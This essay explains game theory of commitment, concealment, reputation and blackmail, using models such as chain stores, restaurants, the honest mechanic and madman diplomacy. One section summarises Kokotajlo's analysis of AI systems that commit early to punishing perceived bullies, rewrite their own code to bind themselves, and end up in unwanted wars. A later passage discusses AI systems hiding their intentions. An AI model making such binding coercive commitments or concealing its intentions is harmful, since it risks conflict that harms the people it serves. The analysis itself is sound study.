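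The threatener must know that his threat can't reach the victim. If he thinks the victim received and ignored it, he may carry it out, leaving both worse off. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to keep moving, avoid eye contact and show no sign of hearing what the crowd shouts. He suggests that troops from elsewhere may be harder to intimidate than local police, who understand the crowd and must keep living among it. The soldiers hide their identities and reactions, but they want everyone to see that threats don't reach them.

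The secret ballot protects workers from an employer who would punish them for voting against him, because he can't find out how they voted. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If workers could choose to show their ballots, the employer could demand to see them. But a voter who can't prove how he voted also can't make a convincing promise about his vote, so he can't sell it or trade it with an ally who wants proof.

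Some people want to be readable only at a particular moment. Schelling describes motorists in a New York suburb who carried a club's membership card. If a policeman stopped a member, the member showed the card and paid a bribe, which the policeman could safely take because the card meant that the driver would keep quiet. The card was useful to the driver because he decided when to show it. If the police could have recognised members on the road, they could have stopped them just to collect bribes.

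### Hiring somebody tougher

An agent that would back down can hand its decision to somebody who wouldn't. Schelling gives a numerical example, which we illustrate with a story. A rival moves first and either holds back or presses her claim. The owner then either stands firm or gives way. The owner's payoff is listed first, and the number in brackets is what a hired agent would get.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses |
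|---|---|---|
| **Stand firm** | 5, 3 (2) | 0, 2 (1) |
| **Give way** | 0, 4 (1) | 1, 5 (0) |

If the owner decides for himself, he will give way when the rival presses, because 1 is better than 0. The rival foresees this, presses and gets 5. But the agent does better by standing firm whatever the rival does. If the owner has irrevocably handed the decision to the agent, the rival would get only 2 by pressing, so she holds back and gets 3. The owner then gets 5. Even if he has to pay the agent's 2 himself, he keeps 3, compared with the 1 he would get by deciding for himself.

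If the rival can't see whether the owner has hired an agent, her choice can't depend on it. If she holds back, the owner gets 5 with or without an agent. If she presses, he gets 1 without an agent and 0 with one. So the owner won't hire an agent if he has to pay even a small fee, and the rival, knowing this, presses. A visible contract is no better if the owner can secretly rewrite it, since he would take the decision back from the agent as soon as she had seen the contract. Schelling therefore wants the agent's instructions to be visibly hard to change. For example, the owner could send a messenger so far away that no new orders can reach him in time.

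Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if owner and agent have no conflict over risk or effort, using unseen contracts as commitments leads only to outcomes that were already Nash equilibria when the owners played for themselves. In Bagwell's market game, the leader therefore gains nothing, because he would secretly tell his agent to choose the ordinary output.

Katz's result has an exception for threats that nobody tests. If the agent works for free and the rival believes he has been hired, she holds back, and the owner has no reason to dismiss him. The same reasoning applies to the *ultimatum game*, in which Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied unseen agents in 1997. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. A proposer who believes he faces a stubborn agent makes a generous offer, so the agent never has to refuse one. But a proposer who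 believes there is no agent makes a low offer, which a secretly hired agent would refuse, leaving the owner with nothing instead of a small gain. An unseen agent therefore helps the owner only if the opponent already believes the owner has one.

### The password

Hiding something can also make a bargain possible in the first place. Kovařík and colleagues describe a founder who invites a partner to join her startup. If he agrees, the business succeeds, and he puts his share of the profit into an account protected by a password of four letters. The founder can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password. If we count refusing the project as 0 for both, the payoffs are:

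| | Founder | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner refuses the project | 0 | 0 |
| Project, no attempt at theft | 100 | 100 |
| Founder guesses the password | 200 | −10 |
| Founder guesses wrong and goes to jail | −999 | 123 |

There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a founder who can't predict her partner would be foolish to guess. The project goes ahead and both get 100.

Now suppose she can simulate him and learn which password he will choose. Stealing the money raises her payoff from 100 to 200, so she will do it if a simulation costs less than 100. Her partner foresees this and refuses the project, so each of them loses 100. She would gladly give up this ability, but as long as she has it, he can't trust her not to use it.

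The partner doesn't need to be completely opaque. If the founder can predict his password with probability *g*, she expects 200*g* − 999(1 − *g*) from trying it, which exceeds 100 only if *g* is above about 92 percent. The threat of jail protects him from anyone who predicts less accurately than that. With a weaker penalty, he would need to be harder to predict.

In their 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues point out that the partner is safe if the founder can learn only the probabilities of his choices. He can choose the password at random, so she would learn from a simulation only that every password is equally likely. She can still find out whether he intends to join the project.

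They use this to prove that the weaker kind of simulation is sometimes better for both players. They start from the game in which Alice could trust Bob's robot partially, then add an option for Bob to stay out and a password that protects his profits. If Alice can foresee the robot's actions, Bob stays out, which leaves both worse off than if she had walked out on him. If she can learn only the probabilities, there is an equilibrium that leaves both better off than walking out does. The deal here depends on Bob's secret coin, even though the coin prevented any deal in the simple trust game.

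### Racing to commit

A visible commitment can change what others do, so each side has a reason to commit first. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. In a face-to-face negotiation there, the first person to make a firm offer wins. But if the buyer and seller bargain by post, the buyer may sign a firm offer of $16,000 when the seller's firm demand for $19,000 is already on its way. Both are then bound, so there is no sale.

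Daniel Kokotajlo generalised the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will give in to anyone who has credibly committed to a threat. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely control what the other does.

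His main example is chicken, in which a driver can commit by throwing out the steering wheel. We can use these payoffs:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If B sees that A has no steering wheel, B can get −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so B swerves.

Now let each driver choose between throwing out the wheel immediately and waiting to see what the other does. A driver who waits will swerve if the other's wheel is gone. If both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 0 on average. If the other driver throws out the wheel immediately with probability *m*, the expected payoffs are:

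- Throw out the wheel: (1 − *m*) − 10*m*
- Wait: −*m*

These are equal when *m* is 1/10. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each throws out the wheel one time in ten, they crash once in a hundred games, and each averages −0.1. They would average 0 if both always waited. If the payoff from a crash were −2 instead of −10, each would throw out the wheel half the time, they would crash in a quarter of games, and each would average −0.5. Making crashes less harmful therefore leaves both drivers worse off, because it encourages them to commit without looking.

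The race also gives each driver a reason not to learn what the other has done. A driver who looks will swerve if the other has committed, which makes it worthwhile for the other to commit. If the other driver knows he is blindfolded, she knows that removing her steering wheel won't influence him. Schelling noticed the same advantage in bargaining by post. A person who is known to be unable to receive messages can't be deterred from his own commitment, so the other side has to hold back.

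Schelling gives another example, inspired by Japanese railway workers who sat on the tracks during a 1957 strike. The driver of an approaching train could set it to a slow speed, jump off in view of the strikers, and climb back on when the train caught up with him. The strikers would then have to move. They could stop him from doing this by chaining themselves to the track and throwing away the key, but only if the driver learned of it before he jumped off.

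This example suggests that the order that matters is the one in which the parties learn of each other's commitments. Kokotajlo makes the general point that an agent gives in to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. An agent that can predict the other side well may learn of a commitment just by thinking about what the other side is likely to do. An agent in a commitment race can therefore have a reason to stop thinking about the other side, as well as a reason not to observe it.

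Kokotajlo worries mainly about advanced AI systems. He imagines two that each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for dividing gains fairly, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may not see this coming in time to choose better commitments, because they feel pressure to commit before they have become wise about it. He answers the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats by saying that people are also bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its own code. He recalls that a friend, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he says she was lucky that she couldn't commit to it. He is unsure how serious the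 problem is and doesn't say that disaster is likely.

### Deciding in advance how to respond

Some decision theorists think that agents can escape the race by being *updateless*. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best given its initial beliefs and follows it whatever it learns later. If it sees that the other driver has thrown out the wheel, it swerves only if that was already its policy. So it can look and think as much as it likes without giving the other driver any power over it.

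For example, a driver could adopt the policy of waiting and offering to toss a coin, but going straight with probability *r* if the other has already thrown out the wheel. Somebody who commits early against this driver expects

(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 1 − 11*r*

If *r* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent, this is less than the 0 that the coin toss offers. If somebody commits early anyway, the driver averages about −1.8 under this policy, which is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving. But if others know his policy, they have no reason to commit early.

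This policy also requires the driver to hide the random draw, though he must let the other driver see the policy itself. If she could foresee the draw, she would throw out her wheel only when he was going to swerve.

Critics of updateless policies reply that a policy is only as good as the beliefs it is based on. Suppose a driver is initially more than 10/11 sure that others will swerve if he commits. The policy that looks best to him is to go straight whatever he learns, and if two such drivers meet, they crash. Thinking for longer before choosing a policy might have corrected his belief, but the more he learns about the other driver's commitments in that time, the more she may gain by making them. Kokotajlo likewise compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which agents would be tempted to do too early.

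Some defenders suggest that an agent should leave its policy open to revision when it discovers considerations it had never thought of. This would prevent some foolish commitments. But another agent could then try to influence the policy by choosing what to reveal, so the first agent still has to decide which discoveries justify a revision. The critics seem right that an updateless policy doesn't end the race by itself, though it helps agents whose initial beliefs about each other are sensible.

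### If others could read everything

Suppose agents could bind themselves whenever they liked, and everyone could read their payoffs, policies and commitments. Secret ways out of a commitment would stop working, and threateners who were bound would no longer have to prove it by carrying out their threats. Hired agents would become more reliable, because owners could no longer rewrite their contracts in secret. Owners would also need them less, since they could bind themselves instead of hiring somebody tougher to act for them.

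A seller who could no longer hide that he would accept $12,000 could instead commit to refusing anything below $16,000. This would serve him at least as well as hiding it, if he did it before the buyer committed to a lower price. Losing this kind of concealment would therefore put more pressure on both sides to commit first. They would be less likely to commit at the same time by accident, provided they could read each other faster than they could bind themselves.

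Soldiers who can't hear threats would lose nothing if others could model them, because they already want the crowd to know they can't hear. A voter would lose the protection of the secret ballot if his employer could predict his vote from his motives. He would then have to commit to ignoring threats.

If the founder could commit herself not to steal, the partner with the password would be safe from her, but her commitment wouldn't bind strangers who could read him just as well. He would still need a random draw that nobody could foresee, and so would the driver who sometimes refuses to swerve. Of the things agents hide in these examples, the result of a random draw is the hardest to replace with a commitment.

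Even AI agents may not become this readable. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a future with several powerful AI systems and no authority over them. It expects systems built by current methods to be complicated and hard for others to interpret. A system could redesign itself to be easier to read, but it would take others a lot of resources to check that it had not first changed something in its surroundings. Differences in ability might also let some systems hide their intentions from others.

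A commitment device can be much simpler than the agent that uses it. The same article suggests that an automatic mechanism, separate from the agent's other reasoning, could be plain enough for outsiders to understand. With the house buyer's bet, the seller only has to read the terms to know that the buyer won't pay more than $16,000, and the buyer can keep everything else to himself.

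## Reputation and doubt about what kind of agent you are

The house buyer can show the seller a binding contract. An agent without one has to rely on its record. If it has kept its promises or carried out its threats many times, others may expect it to do so again, and this expectation is its *reputation*.

An agent can build a reputation only if others are at least slightly unsure what kind of agent it is. If they already know its type, they can work out what it will do next, and its past behavior gives them no reason to revise that prediction.

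### The chain store

The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 how little a record is worth without such doubt. A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local newcomer decides whether to open a rival shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If he does, the store can share the market with him or start a price war. We can use these payoffs for each town:

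| | Newcomer | Store |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Newcomer enters, store shares | ½ | 0 |
| Newcomer enters, store fights | −½ | −1 |

In the twentieth town, the store has no later newcomers to scare off, so it will share the market. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change that, so the store will share there too. The same reasoning covers every earlier town, even the first, where a price war looks like a good investment because it might scare off the other nineteen newcomers. All twenty newcomers therefore enter, and the store gets nothing.

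Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the store had somehow fought every newcomer so far, the next one would still expect it to share the market, because he is certain of its payoffs.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, add a little doubt about what kind of store the newcomers face. Suppose the newcomers think there is a 1 percent chance that the store is *tough*, meaning it would rather fight than share. Otherwise it is *weak* and has the payoffs in the table. A weak store now has a reason to fight, because the first time it shares, everybody learns that it is weak.

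Entering is worthwhile only if the chance of a price war is below one half. More generally, if a newcomer gets *b* when the store shares and *b* − 1 when it fights, entering is worthwhile only if the chance of a fight is below *b*. Suppose a newcomer chooses to enter because the chance of a fight is below one half, and the store fights. A tough store always fights, so the next newcomer divides the earlier belief that the store is tough by the chance of a fight, which more than doubles it. A belief that starts at 1 percent therefore passes 50 percent after at most six such fights, and then even the last newcomer would stay out.

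Working back from the last town, Kreps and Wilson find that a newcomer with *n* towns left, including his own, stays out if

*p* > *b*ⁿ

where *p* is the chance he gives to the store being tough. With *b* = ½ and *p* = 1 percent, the seventh newcomer from the end stays out, because (½)⁷ is 0.8 percent. The sixth from the end enters, because (½)⁶ is 1.6 percent.

The first fourteen newcomers stay out, and a weak store collects 28 without fighting. It earns an average of zero from the last six towns. When the sixth newcomer from the end enters, a weak store fights him 31 percent of the time. If it does fight, the next newcomer raises his estimate of the chance that the store is strong to about 3 percent, which leaves him indifferent between entering and staying out.

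If all twenty newcomers could tell that the weak store was weak, they would all enter and it would get nothing, so its value of being modelled, V, is −28. A tough store would like newcomers to know that it is tough, because then the last six would stay out too.

Making the doubt smaller shortens the period of deterrence surprisingly little. The table shows how many newcomers are left when deterrence ends:

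| Chance the store is tough | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | 6 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 30 |
| One in a million | 19 | 61 |

The profitability of entering matters more. When *b* is 0.8, a newcomer will accept up to an 80 percent chance of a price war, and a 1 percent doubt deters entry in none of the twenty towns.

The store also has to care enough about the future. Fighting costs it 1 now. If it values each town at *d* times the one before, an endless series of quiet towns is worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is less than 1 when *d* is below a third. A weak store that impatient will share with the first newcomer who enters.

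Even if every newcomer knows that the store is weak, each can expect it to fight for the sake of its reputation with the others, as long as none is sure that the others know. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with this observation. Selten's argument requires the weakness to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on, which is the case for few real firms.

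In Milgrom and Roberts's model, newcomers instead allow a small chance that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting, whatever its payoffs. As this chance shrinks towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the prospect of one still keeps newcomers out.

This makes the theory hard to test from the history of price wars, because a store whose reputation deters rivals has no need to fight. Milgrom and Roberts give some suggestive cases. Shipping companies in the early twentieth century used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. Procter & Gamble met fierce price wars when it brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was established, and decided not to enter New York City. In experiments, the political scientists Barbara Walter and Dustin Tingley found that people invest more in a reputation when they expect to play many more rounds,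 as the theory predicts.

### What a patient agent can count on

The chain-store game is a single game with one convenient kind of tough type. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once. The long-lived player has a pure strategy he would most like to commit to as a leader. If his opponents give any positive probability to his being a type that always plays it, he gets nearly the leader's payoff in every Nash equilibrium, provided he is patient enough.

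For example, a restaurant can take trouble over its cooking each evening or cut corners, and a new customer orders either the full menu or a snack. The restaurant's payoff comes first:

| | Customer orders the full menu | Customer orders a snack |
|---|---|---|
| **Restaurant takes trouble** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Restaurant cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The restaurant does better by cutting corners whatever customers order, so on a single evening they order snacks and the restaurant gets a payoff of 1. If it could commit to making an effort, they would order the full menu and it would get 2.

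Now suppose customers think there is a 1 percent chance that the restaurant always takes trouble, and that later customers learn how it cooked. The restaurant can simply imitate that type. A customer orders a snack only if he thinks the chance of good cooking is at most one half, so when the restaurant takes trouble anyway, the belief of those who come after him at least doubles. That can happen at most six times. In the worst case, the restaurant gets 0 from six customers and 2 from everyone after them. If it values each evening at *d* times the one before, its average payoff is at least

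2*d*⁶

This is 1.06 when *d* is 0.9, 1.88 when it is 0.99 and 1.99 when it is 0.999. In equilibrium the restaurant may do something else, but it won't earn less than it could by imitating. If customers were certain of its payoffs, it could keep earning only 1, however patient it was.

This bound holds for the restaurant only because later customers find out how it cooked even when an earlier customer ordered a snack. Levine and Fudenberg have to modify the result for games in which an opponent's choice can hide what the long-lived player would have done. For example, a newcomer who stays out of the market never finds out whether the store would have fought him.

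### Why reputations wear out

Customers usually judge a restaurant by how dinner turned out, which depends on luck as well as the kitchen's effort. Suppose a dinner goes well 90 percent of the time if the kitchen takes care and 60 percent of the time if it cuts corners. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that in such cases a reputation can be very valuable at first but can't last.

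With these odds, a patient restaurant whose payoffs everyone knew could average at most 1.67. A slight chance that it always takes trouble raises this to nearly 2. But suppose customers have become 99 percent sure that it always takes trouble, and assume that otherwise it cuts corners. After one bad dinner they are still 96 percent sure, and the next customer orders the full menu. So the restaurant can cut corners for an evening, gain 1 and lose almost nothing.

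The kitchen will be tempted to cut corners again and again. If it does so every evening, about eight of the next twenty dinners will go badly, compared with two for a careful kitchen. Customers who see eight bad dinners in twenty will be only 16 percent sure that the kitchen is careful.

The slide could stop only if customers rightly expected good cooking from both types. But then they would learn nothing about the type from a bad dinner, and a restaurant that customers judge only by its reputation would have no reason to make an effort. Cripps and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, customers almost surely learn the restaurant's type eventually. The proof covers any reputation for behaviour that the agent would abandon if it played only once and everybody knew its type.

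This doesn't contradict the bound for patient players, which concerns the average payoff calculated at the start. A very patient restaurant may enjoy its reputation for so long that the eventual loss hardly lowers the average. But that is little reassurance to somebody who meets an old firm and doesn't know how far its reputation has worn down. The restaurant can also avoid the loss if customers observe the cooking perfectly, because a single lapse would then expose it, which gives it a reason never to lapse.

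Doubt can disappear even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of a career, neither a worker nor her employers know her ability, and she works hard in order to look able. If one year's output is as informative as everything employers knew beforehand, the first year's output gets half the weight in their estimate of her ability. After ten years, each year's output gets only an eleventh. She gains less and less from effort, so she works less hard. Her employers are never fooled, because they know how hard somebody in her position will work and allow for it.

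Real markets may reach this point fairly quickly. *Learning from Online Ratings* fits a model to eBay's data and estimates that ratings identify a seller's type with more than 95 percent accuracy after 25 transactions.

One remedy is recurring doubt about the agent's type. In *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept, and its type may change each period, for instance because it has new owners. Customers can therefore never be quite sure which type it is. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard. If its type never changes, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium in which it ever works hard. If its type is drawn afresh every period, it doesn't work hard either, because customers can't learn anything about its current type from past results.

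A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's past investment determines its quality. If customers learn only from breakthroughs, a firm with a high reputation has little to gain from another one, so it stops investing until its reputation falls. If they learn only from breakdowns, a firm with a high reputation has the most to lose, so it keeps investing. But after one breakdown, a firm may never find it worthwhile to invest again.

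### Hiding part of the record

Another remedy is to show customers less. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, Ekmekci (2011) supposes that buyers can't see a seller's past results, but a central body, such as an online marketplace, sees them all and announces one of a finite number of ratings. If there is some chance that the seller is committed to good behaviour, some rating system gives the seller nearly the leader's payoff after every possible history, so the reputation no longer wears out.

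A restaurant that displays ten thousand good reviews is little harmed by a bad one. If the public sees only a grade of A or B, and a few bad dinners can lower the grade to a B, the restaurant has to keep making an effort. Customers who see an A also can't gather enough evidence to become certain about the kitchen, so some doubt remains.

Ekmekci also shows that if buyers have no doubt about the seller's type, hiding the record with a rating system of this kind can't raise payoffs above what the players could otherwise reach. Some rating systems make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so it matters who designs them.

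Records can also fail if the people they describe can stop adding to them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) considers players who can keep their current record by not disclosing new results. A player's prospects can then never get worse, so others can't punish him by marking down his good record. This is a reason for a platform to delete old reviews, for example by publishing only the average rating from the last six months, so that sellers can't keep relying on old ratings.

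Short records have their own drawback, since a seller may build up a good rating, exploit it and start again. Earlier work with limited records and fully rational buyers found such cycles. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), which studies reputations built on censored feedback, finds that sellers don't profit from cycles in its setting. Whether a shortened record helps therefore depends on how buyers respond to it and which results are missing.

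### The honest mechanic

Worrying about its reputation makes a restaurant cook better, but *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a mechanic whose worry about his reputation destroys his business.

Each motorist brings in a car that needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability. Only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is 1 from the right repair and -2 from the wrong one, so she won't hire a mechanic who is right only half the time. An honest mechanic gets the same payoffs as the motorist. A dishonest one replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs he has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

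Suppose motorists think there is a 1 percent chance that the mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each new engine doubles the odds that he is dishonest. After eight in a row, motorists are 72 percent sure that he is dishonest, and nobody will hire him again.

Suppose an honest mechanic has, by bad luck, replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he loses his business. If he does a tune-up, he fails this customer but proves he is honest, since a dishonest mechanic never does tune-ups. A patient mechanic will do the tune-up. But the eighth motorist can foresee that he will do a tune-up whatever her car needs. She would be paying for a repair that is wrong half the time, so she doesn't hire him.

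Replacing seven engines in a row is therefore enough to ruin him, so he has the same reason to avoid replacing the seventh. The same reasoning applies to each earlier engine, so even the first motorist refuses to hire him. With these payoffs, the argument holds if he values each customer at more than three quarters of the one before and motorists would always hire a mechanic they knew to be honest. Ely and Välimäki show that without the second condition he may still get some work, but his average payoff falls to zero as he becomes more patient.

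| What motorists know about the mechanic | Honest mechanic's average payoff |
|---|---|
| That he is honest | 1 |
| Nothing beyond the 1% chance of dishonesty | 1 |
| His past repairs | 0 |

The mechanic would do well if motorists knew his disposition, or if they could learn nothing about it. In the second case, each motorist would take the 1 percent risk, and he would have no reason to mislead her. A record ruins him when it reveals something about him and he can distort it.

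Shortening the record doesn't easily solve the problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* studies motorists who see only recent periods. If they can see far enough back to learn anything useful, the market collapses as before. Otherwise, the mechanic gets work, but only because his reputation doesn't affect anyone's decision. No intermediate length lets motorists learn something useful without also giving the mechanic a reason to distort what they see.

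Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, ask how common such cases are. They find that the problem arises when customers can decline to deal with the agent, every action that would attract them can also look like a sign of a bad type, and some worse action looks better. They suggest that doctors, stockbrokers and the International Monetary Fund may face the same problem as the mechanic. The mechanic's problem persists even if motorists learn whether past repairs worked, as long as that information is sometimes wrong.

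A chance of meeting a mechanic who is bound to be honest helps less readily than it does in the restaurant case. Motorists would always hire if more than a third of mechanics were bound to be honest. But Wolitzky explains that when mechanics committed to honesty or dishonesty are both rare, the committed honest ones help only if they are vastly more common than the committed dishonest ones. An ordinary honest mechanic still has to show that he isn't dishonest, and the wrong repair is still the quickest way to do it.

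A customer with many cars could solve the problem by hiring the mechanic long enough to learn what he is like, but a motorist who visits once pays the whole cost of learning this and gets little of the benefit. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run aims.

Advisers may face a similar temptation. In Stephen Morris's 2001 model of political correctness, which Wolitzky summarises, an adviser is either unbiased or always wants the same decision. If both kinds care much more about a later decision than about the present one, neither gives any useful advice now. If their advice were useful, an unbiased adviser would avoid recommending what a biased one would, even when it was right, to avoid seeming biased.

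Some evidence suggests that customers put this kind of pressure on experts. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines vehicle emission inspections in California, where motorists were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. They also responded to how often a firm failed other people's cars. This differs from the mechanic's problem, because a motorist may be glad of a pass the car should not have received. But an inspector who failed only the cars that should have failed could still lose business to a more lenient one.

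### Seeming mad

A weak store benefits if its rivals think there is a small chance that it enjoys price wars. Several political leaders have hoped to benefit in the same way by making others think they might be mad. People who can tell that a leader is sane won't believe his threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but they may believe the same threat from a leader who seems not to care what happens.

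Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can be wise to pretend to be mad, and Daniel Ellsberg, then working on the theory of threats, lectured on the political uses of madness in 1959. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 his administration put American forces on a worldwide alert, and eighteen nuclear-armed bombers flew patterns near the Soviet border for three days. Historians still disagree about the purpose of the alert, which may have been to deter a Soviet attack on China.

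To see when such a strategy could work, suppose that giving in would cost the target 2 and a war would cost it 10. The target thinks the leader is mad with probability *p*. A mad leader attacks if the target refuses, and a sane one doesn't. But a mad leader may also attack after the target has given in, with probability *s*. The target then expects to lose 10*p* by refusing and 2 + 10*ps* by giving in, so it gives in only if

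*p*(1 − *s*) > 2/10

| Chance that a mad leader attacks anyway | Target gives in if the chance of madness exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 80% or more | Never |

Seeming mad is a tempting strategy because the worse a war would be, the smaller the chance of madness needed to make the target give in. If the target would lose 2,000 in a war instead of 10, and giving in would certainly prevent it, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the leader is mad would be enough. But while a reputation for madness makes the leader's threats more credible, he also has to seem sane enough to keep his promise to stop when he gets what he wants, and the same reputation makes that harder to believe.

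A weak chain store can keep its reputation by paying for one price war when a newcomer tests it, but a sane leader feigning madness can't start a nuclear war to keep his when a nuclear threat fails. The first serious test exposes him, so he has to rely on less extreme signs of madness, such as alerts and outbursts, which a sane leader can also produce.

The political scientists Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2020 that madman tactics usually fail. Targets miss the message, don't believe it, or believe it but still won't give in because they don't trust the leader to leave them alone afterwards. The 1969 alert may be an example of a missed message. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri cite the belief that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, didn't understand what Nixon was trying to tell him. They also point out that the military movements increased the risk of an accident.

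Roseanne McManus, another political scientist, compared Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi in a 2019 study. She argued that a leader gains most from a reputation for madness if others think he has extreme preferences about one issue but still weighs consequences. A target can expect such a leader, unlike one who seems irrational about everything, to stop once he has what he wants on that issue, so *s* is low. Jonathan Stevenson made a similar comparison in 2017 between Nixon, who tried to look as if his enemies had pushed him too far, and Donald Trump, whose threats towards North Korea looked like his normal behaviour.

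In 2025 McManus wrote that Nixon, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein, Gaddafi and Trump had all failed to win disputes by coercion despite their reputations for madness. Turkey's release of the American pastor Andrew Brunson in 2018, after Trump threatened its economy, may be among the exceptions. Famous failures are also weak evidence about how often the strategy works. As with the chain store, a threat that fully succeeds may leave no dispute to study, and leaders may try to seem mad mainly when they have little else to threaten with.

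Experiments avoid this problem, though their subjects are members of the public rather than governments. Joshua Schwartz reported survey experiments in 2023 in which a leader's apparent madness gave some advantage in bargaining with foreign opponents. It also did the leader significant harm at home, which could cancel the advantage if the opponent expects that harm to restrain him. A leader can try to avoid the harm by hiding his behaviour from his own public, and most Americans knew nothing of the 1969 alert. But a secret signal is easier for its target to misread.

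A leader can also undermine the strategy by talking about it. During trade talks with South Korea, Trump told his negotiators to warn that "this crazy guy" would pull out of the deal, and the remark became public. McManus argues that Trump weakens the belief that he is really mad when he says he is relying on seeming mad. A weak store would have the same problem if it announced that it was weak but intended to fight for the sake of its reputation.

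The danger increases if both sides try it. Kreps and Wilson analyse a store and a single repeated rival. Each is unsure whether the other is tough and keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first. The first to give in shows that it was weak. With the payoffs used above and ten rounds to go, the store will keep fighting if it thinks there is about a 5 percent chance per round that the rival will give in, and the rival will keep fighting if it thinks there is about a 10 percent chance that the store will. Two weak players can therefore keep hurting each other for many rounds, even if both were almost certain at the start that the other was weak.

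Allies watch these disputes as well. Countries that have honoured their alliances are more likely to find new allies, and alliances that look unreliable are more likely to end up at war. An ally wants to know that a leader will defend it even when that means losses, much as the driver in the desert wants to know that the hitchhiker will pay. A leader who convinces his enemies that nobody can predict what he will do also gives his allies reason to doubt that he will defend them.

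## Blackmail and the refusal to pay

A leader who feigns madness wants his targets to believe he will carry out his threats. A target can respond by becoming someone who never gives in, so that threatening him is a waste of effort. This protects him only if the person making the threat can tell beforehand that he won't give in.

Decision theorists use the word *blackmail* broadly, for a threat that has some downside for the threatener, either in making it or in carrying it out, and that nobody would make without expecting the victim to give in. *Extortion and trade negotiations* separates such threats from ordinary bargaining by looking at the default, meaning what happens if nobody makes a demand. A customer who buys bread is better off than if the baker had never opened her shop, whereas a shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop is worse off than if the gang had stayed away.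 The two cases are otherwise alike. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, once the gang has made its threat, both sides do better if the shopkeeper pays than if the shop burns.

In law and everyday speech, blackmail usually means demanding money to keep a secret. Levy (2007) discusses why this is a crime when it is generally legal to reveal the same damaging truth without asking for anything, in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*. A person can defeat this kind of blackmail by being open about the facts, because the blackmailer can then no longer threaten to reveal them. Openness about the facts doesn't help the shopkeeper, who needs the gang to know how he will respond.

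### When a threat is worth making

Suppose that making a threat costs the blackmailer *k*, and carrying it out costs her *e*. If the victim pays, she gets *R*. If he refuses, she always carries out the threat. She thinks he will pay with probability *q*, so on average she gains

*qR* − (1 − *q*)*e* − *k*

This is positive, and the threat worth making, when

*q* > (*e* + *k*)/(*R* + *e*)

With *R* = 10, *e* = 2 and *k* = 1, the threshold is 3/12, or 25 percent.

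Now suppose the victim loses 10 if he pays and 30 if she carries out the threat. A *refuser* never pays and a *payer* always does. The table shows what each gets if the blackmailer can read him perfectly, and if she knows only how many people in his group pay:

| | She can read him | Hidden in a group where 40% pay | Hidden in a group where 20% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Payer | −10 | −10 | 0 |

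The blackmailer leaves a known refuser alone. If the refuser is hidden in a group where 40 percent pay, she threatens everyone and harms him when he refuses, so being readable is worth 30 to him. A payer never gains from being readable, and he gains 10 by hiding in the group where only 20 percent pay.

Payers in that group are safe because of the refusers around them. As long as payers make up less than a quarter of the group, nobody is threatened, so nobody has to refuse and payers lose nothing by being willing to pay. If more people gradually become payers and their share passes 25 percent, blackmailers start making threats, and the remaining refusers suffer most.

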